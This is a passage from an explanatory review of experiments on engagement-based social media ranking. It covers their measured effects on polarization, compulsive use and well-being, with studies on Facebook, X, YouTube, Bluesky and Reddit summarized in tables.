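Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual ones. Economists have usually trusted what people do more than what they say, partly because people can say anything in a survey without consequence. Someone who tells a researcher that she wants fewer angry tweets may be describing who she would like to be, or giving the answer she thinks the researcher approves of.

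The survey answers in Milli and colleagues' study don't look much like attempts to seem virtuous, though. Users objected to hostility against their own side but tolerated it against the other, which doesn't make them look very virtuous. They also rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall, so they weren't just expressing a dislike of algorithms. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People's considered preferences may be more tolerant than their habits on some subjects but less tolerant on politics.

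In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) compared recommendations based on people's actual preferences with recommendations based on their ideal ones. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, and trained models to predict both answers. In the main experiment, with 6,488 new participants, some people received the article predicted to best match their actual preferences and others the one predicted to best match their ideal preferences. The model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a celebrity's disputed paternity, while the model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend an article with personal finance tips.

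The researchers compared the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles. Ratings were on a seven-point scale.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |

If the three experimental groups were about equal in size, the two models agreed for roughly four people in ten, so for them there was no conflict. For the rest, the title's claim that ideal preferences make users "better off" depends on the measure, because people enjoyed the gossip more but approved more of the finance tips. Someone might reasonably choose the gossip after a long day's work, and a wish to appear sensible could explain some of the approval. Participants also said they would pay somewhat more for the service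 that followed their ideal preferences, but the question was hypothetical.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers by asking 20 social media users aged 18 to 24 to arrange a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants chose more reliable sources than an engagement-maximizing feed did, and considered the result more satisfying. But the researchers deliberately picked people who engaged with worse news than they said they wanted, so the interviews cannot establish how common this mismatch is. People may also choose more high-minded news for someone else than they would for themselves.

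A gap between what people say and what they do therefore doesn't show which to believe, and the answer probably varies with the content. Readers enjoy celebrity gossip, which is a good reason to take their clicks on it seriously. The case for believing what users say is stronger for angry political posts, because readers of the ranked political tweets felt angrier and no happier, and people often reply to such posts to object to them. X seems to have decided that angry replies were a poor sign of what people wanted to see.

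## Does engagement ranking make people more polarized?

Milli and colleagues found that the political tweets Twitter's ranking picked in early 2023 left readers feeling worse about the other side, but they measured only reactions to single tweets. Other researchers have tested for lasting change by altering people's feeds for days or months and then asking about their politics. In most of these experiments, there was no detectable change in affective polarization. In the others, it shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

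Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer. People rate each party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and the measure is the gap between the two ratings. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the last four decades. That comes to about 24 points, and much of the growth happened before anyone had a ranked feed. A feed that added two points would match more than three years of the trend but explain only a small part of the total increase.

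Researchers have two main ideas about how ranking could polarize people. The filter-bubble account is that a feed shows a user more posts from the side she already favours, which moves her further in that direction. The hostility account is that ranking favours posts that attack the other side, and that reading them makes people like that side less. A feed could have either effect without the other.

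### Switching the algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, academics ran a group of experiments in cooperation with Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave a chronological feed to some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users for three months. These people spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their affective polarization and other political attitudes did not detectably change.

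Nyhan and colleagues tested the filter-bubble account more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). They cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of their roughly 23,000 participants, and again found no measurable effect on attitudes. Removing reshared posts or political advertisements, as other experiments in the project did, did not reduce polarization either.

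The chronological feed changed several things at once, so its null result is hard to interpret. It showed people more untrustworthy posts, which might make them more hostile, and fewer uncivil posts, which might make them less hostile, and these effects could cancel out. Besides having different objectives, ranked and chronological feeds draw on different pools of posts and follow different rules. Comparing them measures the combined effect of these differences on people who already use the platform.

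Bagchi and colleagues raised a different objection in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). After the election, Meta temporarily changed Facebook's ranking to limit false claims about voter fraud. The control group used this emergency version, so for part of the study Guess and colleagues were comparing a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm. Guess and colleagues defended their work in a reply. They assigned feeds at random, so their comparison is still fair for the months in which it ran. The objection was also mainly about how much misinformation people saw, and it does not show that attitudes would have changed under the normal ranking. But because emergency measures were in place for part of the study, its null result is weaker evidence about ordinary times.

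### Switching it on

Turning off a ranking algorithm may reveal little about how it affected people earlier. Suppose a ranked feed introduces a woman to ten political campaigners and she follows them all. If she then moves to a chronological feed, she will still get their posts. An experimenter who compares her with someone still on the ranked feed might find no difference between them, even if the algorithm had changed the views of both.

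Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, looked for this kind of persistence by switching some users from a ranked feed to a chronological one and others from chronological to ranked. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the two feeds. Without X's involvement, the researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had previously used the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one.

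The table compares people who had to switch with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. Effects are in standard deviations.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
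| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant in every row but the last, while none of the effects of switching it off were. For example, 25% of those who moved to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The group that could switch the algorithm off was three times as large as the group that could switch it on, so an equal shift in the opposite direction would have been easy to detect.

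The accounts people followed help explain the difference. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. The ranked feed had fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed (11% versus 27%), more from political activists (27% versus 22%), and slightly more conservative posts (17% versus 15%). People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, though only a small part of the sample supplied these data. People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts.

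The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the two groups of users. X made the ranked feed the default, so users of the chronological feed had chosen to switch to it, and they may react differently to the same posts. They were slightly older, and were more likely to be white and to have been to college. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

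Persistence could explain why the Meta experiments found no change in people's views on issues. It is less convincing for affective polarization, which did not change on X even when people switched the algorithm on. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, so some of those people may have used it before and already felt its effects. Gauthier and colleagues suggest instead that feelings about the parties are too rigid to change much in a few weeks.

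X's algorithm may still have moved Republicans and Democrats further apart on some issues, without changing how they felt about each other. The shift to the right seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

The experiment does not show whether optimizing for engagement caused the shift. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that X promoted the most engaging political posts, which in this setting happened to be conservative. His explanation fits the recorded feeds, where ranked posts averaged 13,212 likes and chronological posts averaged 2,781. But Gauthier and colleagues also warn that a feed's effects depend on its owner's preferences, and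 an owner who wanted more conservative posts could have produced a similar pattern. Whether a move to the right is harmful also depends on one's politics, so this result is hard to use as evidence of a specification failure.

### Making recommendations more one-sided

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with nearly 9,000 people, that tested the filter-bubble account on a working imitation of YouTube. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), describes the method for three of them. Each participant started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four recommendations, and could watch up to five videos. The researchers had collected recommendations from YouTube and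 edited them into two versions. The slanted version mostly offered videos from the same side as the last one watched, while the balanced version offered equal numbers from both sides.

Participants could choose what to watch, which is an advantage over experiments that assign videos, because those partly measure a video's effect on people who would never have clicked on it. Changing the recommendations affected which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had very little effect on their opinions.

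According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on especially susceptible people. They also did not test whether YouTube's own recommendations drift toward extreme videos, which is a question for audits. But they used recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own, so if one-sided feeds changed minds quickly, they should have seen some sign of it. Together with the three-month Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, these results are fairly good evidence against a strong, fast filter-bubble effect.

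### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether seeing hostile political posts makes people more polarized, using X feeds in the summer of 2024. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight features, such as animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. About a third of the posts participants saw were political, and about a third of those were hostile, so hostile posts made up 10.6% of the average feed.

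The study lasted ten days, with three days of normal use before the feeds changed. In an experiment with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, so that group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics, which increased exposure by 23%.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the study 2.1 points warmer toward the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more ended 2.5 points colder than theirs (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny or about twice the estimates. But the two results support each other because they come from separate groups and point in opposite directions, as the hostility account predicts. Ratings of anger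 and sadness that the extension collected inside the feed also moved by about four or five points on a 100-point scale, but surveys after the study found no lasting effect on emotions.

The two effects were about the same size, even though far more posts were removed than added. Removing 91% of hostile posts takes away almost 10% of an average feed, while increasing them by 23% adds only about 2.4%. Per post, adding hostility seems to have had about four times as much effect as removing it. The added posts may have been unusually potent, because the researchers took them from other participants' feeds and matched them to the user's side. But the intervals are so wide that chance is at least as likely an explanation.

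Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party, but they did not test whether engagement ranking puts those posts in the feed. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed increased the share of hostile political tweets by 3.1 percentage points. If effects are proportional to the number of posts, that increase would reduce people's warmth toward the other party by about 0.7 points based on Piccardi's experiment that removed hostile posts, or about 3 points based on the one that added them. These estimates are crude because the two teams defined hostility differently and studied different years. The lower one seems more plausible because Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on polarization when they switched on X's whole algorithm.

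All participants used X on a desktop computer, identified with a party, and had feeds in which at least 5% of posts were political. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so we don't know whether the effect lasted even a week, or whether it would have grown if the altered feed had continued.

### Five alternative rankings for six months

Stray and colleagues used the same technique on a much larger scale. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political groups, chose three of the entries, and added two designs of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of the five to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of each person in the treatment groups. The control group kept the platforms' own rankings. The algorithms worked as follows:

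- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that software rated high on qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same, but also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations about the parties, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
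- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- *Add News* inserted stories on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed.

Across all five, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD relative to the control group. If the index follows a bell curve, a shift of that size moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. On the thermometer, the gap between the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points. *Add News* (0.044 SD) and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* (0.042 SD) produced the largest reductions, the only two that were statistically significant on their own.

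Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-point result as similar to the 2.1 points in Piccardi and colleagues' earlier experiment on X, but the earlier experiment measured warmth toward the other party, while theirs measured the gap between warmth toward one's own party and warmth toward the other. Part of the change in that gap came from people cooling toward their own party, so warmth toward opponents rose by less than 1.5 points. Cooling slightly toward one's own party does count as becoming less polarized, but it is not quite what most people hope for from a feed that brings groups together.

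Some of these results could also be due to chance. The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance. If the algorithms had no effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% test about 40% of the time. Three of the ten passed. The estimates for all five algorithms pointed toward less polarization, but this is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would give, because the algorithms shared a control group. The agreement with the earlier study on X is probably stronger evidence. The effect is likely real, but its exact size is quite uncertain.

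The algorithms, including *Add News*, had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, knowledge of the news or well-being. The effect of *Add News* on polarization fits poorly with the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, where moving to a chronological feed greatly increased the share of news but left polarization unchanged. This might be because *Add News* drew on a balanced list of outlets, whereas a chronological feed shows posts from whichever outlets the user already follows.

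Time spent fell slightly on Facebook (by 0.37 minutes a day) and Reddit (by 0.2 minutes), but rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X. The increase on X, like Facebook's experience with angry reactions, suggests that some of the hostility in feeds doesn't benefit the company. But the figures cover only desktop use, and X may have been optimizing for something other than time on the site.

Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. Most of this decline came from *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*, which inserted posts from sources the user had not chosen to follow. *Add News* reduced polarization the most but was among the worst for users' experience. Whether it made the feed slightly better or slightly worse therefore depends on whether the feed is meant to reduce social conflict or to please its users.

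Like Vendrov and Nixon's estimate of lost life years, these results measure a missed benefit more than damage. The new feeds could have reduced hostility that comes from television or family arguments even if the platforms' own feeds had no effect. The experiment that added hostile posts to X is better evidence of damage, because it made people colder than the normal feed did.

Quattrociocchi thought the Meta experiments complemented the result from X. An expert commenting on the study of hostile posts, also for Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that changing the political balance of a feed often does little, whereas changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. That could reconcile the wider set of findings, and it fits most of the experiments so far. However, only two of them targeted animosity, and the larger of those also tested algorithms that did other things.

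### Feeds that researchers built themselves

Outsiders who study Facebook or X can never be sure what its ranking optimizes for. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets anyone write a feed, and a team led by William Brady used this to compare three algorithms whose workings it knew. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of the three for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the control feed was chronological. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the small number of users who post the most and are often the most extreme.

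The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users also came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently. These findings are about what people saw and what they thought of others, so they do not show that the users themselves came to dislike the other party more.

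The Bluesky results from Brady's team fill a gap in the case against engagement ranking. On X, the owner's preferences might explain why the ranked feed contained more hostility or more conservative posts. Brady's team wrote its own engagement algorithm with no such preferences to serve, and it still amplified outrage. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and an algorithm built by academics is presumably much weaker than X's, so the size of the increase in outrage may not carry over to other platforms.

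The diversified feed showed fewer toxic and outraged posts than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. In Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, Brady says the team made no top-down decisions about content and only gave users a more equal voice. But according to Northwestern University, the design also made toxic posts less likely and constructive posts more likely, so it may not have been entirely neutral about content.

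D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied how committed partisans' behaviour affects what everyone else sees. Participants looked at ten news articles about the same event, chose one to read, and could then say they would like or share it. Each click added 1 to the article's popularity, and a like or share added another η. The researchers controlled personalization with a parameter λ. A click from someone in another political group (left, centre or right) counted for only 1 − λ, so at λ = 0 everyone had the same ranking and at λ = 1 each group had its own.

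In a preliminary experiment with 432 people, those with strong views liked or shared about half of what they read, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else. A difference of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose 60 people click on a centrist article and 18 of them like it, while 40 people click on a partisan article and 20 of them like it. If each click is worth one point and likes are ignored, the centrist article leads by 60 to 40. If each like adds 100 points, the partisan article leads by 2,040 to 1,860. The order changes once a like adds more than 10 points.

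In the main experiment, 1,534 people used rankings that changed as earlier participants clicked. The experiment compared a shared ranking based only on clicks (λ = 0, η = 0) with personalized rankings that strongly rewarded likes and shares (λ = 1, η = 100). With the personalized rankings, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones. Centrist articles had an average position of 2.4 out of 10 in the shared ranking. In the ranking for right-leaning users, they dropped to 5.5, while articles from the extreme right rose from 7.7 to 3.2.

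The experiment changed personalization and the reward for engagement together, so it cannot separate their effects. When the researchers varied each one alone in simulations, personalization had the larger effect on how much left- and right-leaning readers' clicks differed. The statistics are also less secure than you would expect from the number of participants, because participants influenced later users of the same ranking, and there were only three independent rankings for each topic under each condition.

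A simple count of clicks and likes was enough to push extreme articles up the page. Like MusicLab's download list, it was not a powerful optimizer. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people chose to read, not what they came to believe, and the YouTube experiments give some reason to think that what people read can change a good deal before their opinions do.

### What individual trials leave out

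In nearly all of these experiments, researchers changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left the rest of the platform alone. But a ranking also affects what politicians, journalists and ordinary users post. Suppose a platform's ranking raises polarization by an amount D through each person's own feed, and by a further amount G because politicians everywhere have learned to be nastier. If an experimenter gives some users a different feed, they escape D. They do not escape G, because the politicians are still posting for everyone else. The trial compares

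control group: D + G

treatment group: G

and finds a difference of D, however large G is.

The complaints that Facebook's researchers collected from political parties in 2019 were about G. If the Polish party was right that the new ranking had made its posts more negative, a Polish user who switched to a chronological feed would still have received those posts, as would everyone in the control group. G can also reach people who have no account, through television coverage or politicians' speeches. D'Ignazi and colleagues let participants affect one another through the ranking, but the supply of articles stayed fixed.

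Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization more than their trial did, because creators would adapt and less polarized users would share less polarizing material. This is plausible but untested. Politicians might also learn to write posts that software rates as compassionate while staying just as hostile, or carry on as before because their supporters like attacks. The best test would be to change the ranking for whole countries or regions at different times and track both what people post and how they feel. Companies could do this, since Facebook has changed its ranking country by country, but the results would be noisy because there are few countries and their politics differ in many other ways.

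The browser extensions also worked only on desktop computers, whereas most people use social media mainly on their phones. If participants did a third of their scrolling on a desktop, and the effect was proportional to exposure, using the new ranking on every device would have increased the fall from 0.027 SD to about 0.08 SD, which is still small.

Duration is harder to adjust for. The longest of these experiments lasted six months, and many people have used ranked feeds for over a decade. Small effects could accumulate over that time, or they could level off as people get used to a feed. Stray and colleagues think the effect they measured had levelled off, because industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. But that experience is about how people use a platform, and political feelings may take longer to settle. The experiments also all took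 place in the United States, mostly around elections, and people's feelings about the two long-established parties there may be unusually hard to change.

The table lists the experiments by what the researchers changed.

| Study | What changed | Participants | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram feeds became chronological | About 23,000 and 21,000 | 3 months | No detectable effect on polarization or other attitudes |
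| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources on Facebook | About 23,000 | 3 months | No measurable effect on attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on or off | 4,965 | 7 weeks | On: policy views 0.12 SD more conservative. Off: no detectable change. Affective polarization unchanged in both |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted or balanced video recommendations on an imitation of YouTube | Nearly 9,000 | 23 minutes of viewing on average | Very little effect on opinions |
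| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile political posts on X | 1,256 | 10 days, 7 with altered feeds | 2.1 points warmer or 2.5 points colder toward the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit | 9,386 | 6 months | Polarization down 0.027 SD, or about 1.5 points |
| Northwestern University | Engagement, chronological or "diversified extremity" feed on Bluesky | 2,000 | 8 weeks | Engagement feed raised outrage and perceived hostility |
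| D'Ignazi and colleagues | Personalized news rankings that rewarded likes and shares | 1,534 | One session of up to 40 minutes | About 20% more clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side; attitudes not measured |

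## Does engagement ranking cause compulsive use and harm well-being?

People who call feeds addictive usually claim that people scroll for longer than they want to, that scrolling makes them unhappy, and that engagement ranking is to blame. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Someone might spend an hour more on Instagram each night than they meant to without becoming less happy. Someone else might feel miserable after looking at friends' holiday photos, but they could have seen the same photos in a chronological feed.

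The complaint about ranking matters most for deciding whether feeds are a specification failure. If people overuse social media because their phones are always within reach, or because all their friends are there, a platform without ranking would cause much the same problems. But the main experiments on overuse and on quitting social media did not change how platforms ranked posts.

### Using apps more than one wants to

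*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today increases demand for it tomorrow. This can be harmless on its own, since someone who practises the piano may want to play more the next day. A self-control problem means that people consume more today than they would have chosen in advance, which is close to what compulsive use means here.

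In 2020 the three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an Android app that recorded screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit formation, the economists paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

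To measure self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not override it immediately. Someone with perfect self-control would have little use for this tool. Participants earned nothing by setting limits, yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using those limits into the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

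The figure of 22 minutes understates the long-run effect, because overuse today strengthens the habit and so increases use later. The payment experiment gives an idea of how much. For each minute that people cut while the payments lasted, they used the apps for 0.34 minutes less in the next three weeks (19/56) and 0.21 minutes less in the three weeks after that (12/56). If the effect kept shrinking at the same rate, the later reductions would add up to

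0.34 + 0.21 + 0.14 + … ≈ 0.92

minutes for each minute cut. Someone who permanently avoided 22 minutes a day of overuse would therefore end up using the apps for about 22 × 1.92, or 42, minutes a day less. The researchers' own model is more elaborate and gives 48 minutes, or 31% of use.

Participants predicted quite accurately that the payments would reduce their use even after the payments ended. They also learned of the payments three weeks in advance, so anyone who took habits into account should have started cutting down early to make the paid reduction easier. But their early reduction was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who act on what they know about their habits.

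The estimate of 31% depends on simplifying mathematical assumptions, such as linear demand. It also assumes that the limits removed the whole self-control problem. They probably removed only part of it, because participants in the control group repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps, and people who do not foresee their own lapses have no reason to guard against them. In that case, the true figure is higher. On the other hand, the surveys walked people through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, and some may have set stricter limits than they would have chosen on their own. The participants were volunteers who had clicked on advertisements, but reweighting them to resemble the American population increased the estimate. Gentzkow has done litigation consulting for clients that include Facebook, though the result is unfavorable to Facebook.

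A more basic limitation is that the 31% covers more than ranked feeds, because one of the six "apps" was web browsers, which people also use for banking and recipes. The study also predates the spread of short videos across most of the large platforms, so overuse of feeds may have changed since.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary of the experiment, stresses how much people differ. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants did not want to change their phone use, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. A feed could be fine for the first group and a serious nuisance for the second, and a platform that looked only at average time spent could not tell the two groups apart.

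People can overuse social media and still be better off with it than without it. The economists estimate that self-control problems cost each user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year across 254 million American users. But they cite estimates that each large platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to Americans. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that people are worse off than they would be with a feed they could easily put down, but a good deal better off than with no feed at all.

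### Users who would rather a platform did not exist

Researchers usually estimate what a platform is worth by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up. This method assumes that a person who quits is no worse off than if the platform had never existed, which seems doubtful if all their friends stay on it. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the two selves makes a similar assumption, since its user can always avoid the feed's harms by staying away.

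Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this assumption on more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They first asked active users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much users would need if the other participating students at their university had also been asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether users would want all participating students' accounts deactivated, including their own, and how much they would pay or need to be paid for that. Real payments could depend on the answers, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

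| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit if others are quitting | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to quit, including themselves | $24 | $6 |

The same students who wanted $55 to leave TikTok on their own would, on average, have paid $24 for everyone to leave together. A simple model explains how both can be true. Let u(1, X) be the value of using the platform when a fraction X of other people use it, and u(0, X) the value of not using it. Set the value of a world where nobody uses it to zero. The amount a user needs to quit alone is then

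u(1, X) − u(0, X) = 55,

and the value of the platform's existence to her is

u(1, X) = −24.

Subtracting the first from the second gives u(0, X) = −79. For the average user in this sample, being off TikTok while everyone else is on it is $79 worse than TikTok not existing. Using TikTok reduces that loss to $24, so she uses it. For Instagram, the losses are $53 and $6.

Asked why they stayed, students most often cited fear of missing out. The researchers' later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), also lists entertainment, information and addiction. TikTok users would pay an average of $24 for a campus without the app, and the average rose to $43 when students who did not use it were included.

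Users were more divided than the averages show. About 60% of TikTok users would have paid for everyone to quit, but only 46% of Instagram users would have. The choice was also somewhat hypothetical, because the researchers told students that they would carry out the mass deactivation only if they could recruit two-thirds of the university. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%. Only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who started the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who dislike social media were presumably more willing. When the researchers repeated the exercise with map apps, users placed a large positive value on the apps' existence, which suggests that the social media results don't simply reflect a dislike of technology companies or other people's screen time.

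These results weaken the argument that people must benefit from feeds because they choose to use them, but they are much weaker evidence that ranking is to blame. As Bursztyn and colleagues point out, users with perfect self-control could fall into the same trap, and so could users of a chronological Instagram if everyone used it. Ranking might make the trap worse by making a feed more central to what friends talk about, but the experiment did not test that.

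A company that optimizes for use has a reason to increase it by any available means. Bursztyn and colleagues note in their later summary that a platform can increase demand by making life worse for non-users, for instance with features that sharpen the division between people with and without accounts. If such a feature increases use, it could pass an A/B test as easily as one that improves the product.

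### What happens when people stop

The most direct way to test whether social media makes people unhappy is to pay some of them to stop using it. The largest such experiment was part of the same project with Meta as the experiments on chronological feeds and like-minded sources. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They offered 27% of the users on each platform $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The rest received $25 to deactivate for just the first week, so the two payment groups differed mainly in the following five weeks.

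At the end, participants answered questions about how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Those who stayed off Facebook scored 0.060 SD better on an index of the three, and those who stayed off Instagram scored 0.041 SD better. After the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had planned to test, only the Facebook result remained statistically significant. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

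Other experiments by overlapping teams found effects of similar size. The indexes of well-being differ somewhat, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| What people did | For how long | Change in well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Used six phone apps less, for pay | 3 weeks | +0.09 SD |
| Set their own time limits | Up to 6 weeks | +0.04 SD, not significant |
| Deactivated Facebook, in an earlier experiment | 4 weeks | +0.09 SD |
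| Deactivated Facebook before the 2020 election | 5 extra weeks | +0.06 SD |
| Deactivated Instagram before the 2020 election | 5 extra weeks | +0.04 SD, not significant after adjustment |

All of these effects are small. An improvement of 0.06 SD moves the median person to about the 52nd percentile. Averaged over the three feelings and the two platforms, the effect in the election study was equivalent to about four people in a hundred saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The authors compare it with psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average. Leaving Facebook, which participants were paid $150 to do, therefore had about a fifth of the effect of a course of treatment.

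In the phone experiment, the improvement came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. In the election study, happiness changed the most and anxiety the least. The election itself may have affected the results, since the control group's mood worsened by 0.07 to 0.09 SD as election day approached. However, people who were more engaged in politics did not benefit significantly more from leaving.

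These experiments could understate the harm for two reasons. People who quit Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps, and people who quit Facebook spent about three-quarters of theirs that way. Some of those apps, such as TikTok and YouTube, also have ranked feeds, and if every ranked feed made people equally unhappy, swapping one for another would show no effect. A person who quits alone also misses out on what her friends are doing online, a loss that Bursztyn and colleagues measured and that would disappear if everyone quit.

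The experiments could also overstate the harm. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the election study, and those who accept money to leave a platform may be the ones who enjoy it least. Participants knew what they had given up, and some may have felt they ought to report feeling better. If time on the platform were causing the harm, one might also expect heavy users to gain the most from quitting, but the effects did not differ significantly between people above and below the median in use.

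Another reason deactivation is a poor test of ranking is that it removes the whole platform, including the parts people like, such as messages from friends. Suppose contact with friends on Facebook improves a woman's mood by 0.10 SD and the ranking worsens it by 0.16 SD. Deactivating would then improve her mood by only 0.06 SD, while making the ranking harmless would improve it by 0.16 SD. The small effects of deactivation therefore do not rule out larger effects of ranking.

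However, in the trial by Stray and colleagues, alternative rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, which gives some reason to doubt that engagement ranking does it great harm. Someone who thinks ranking does serious damage could reasonably reply that the team designed those alternatives to reduce polarization, not to make people happier.

### The dispute over adolescents

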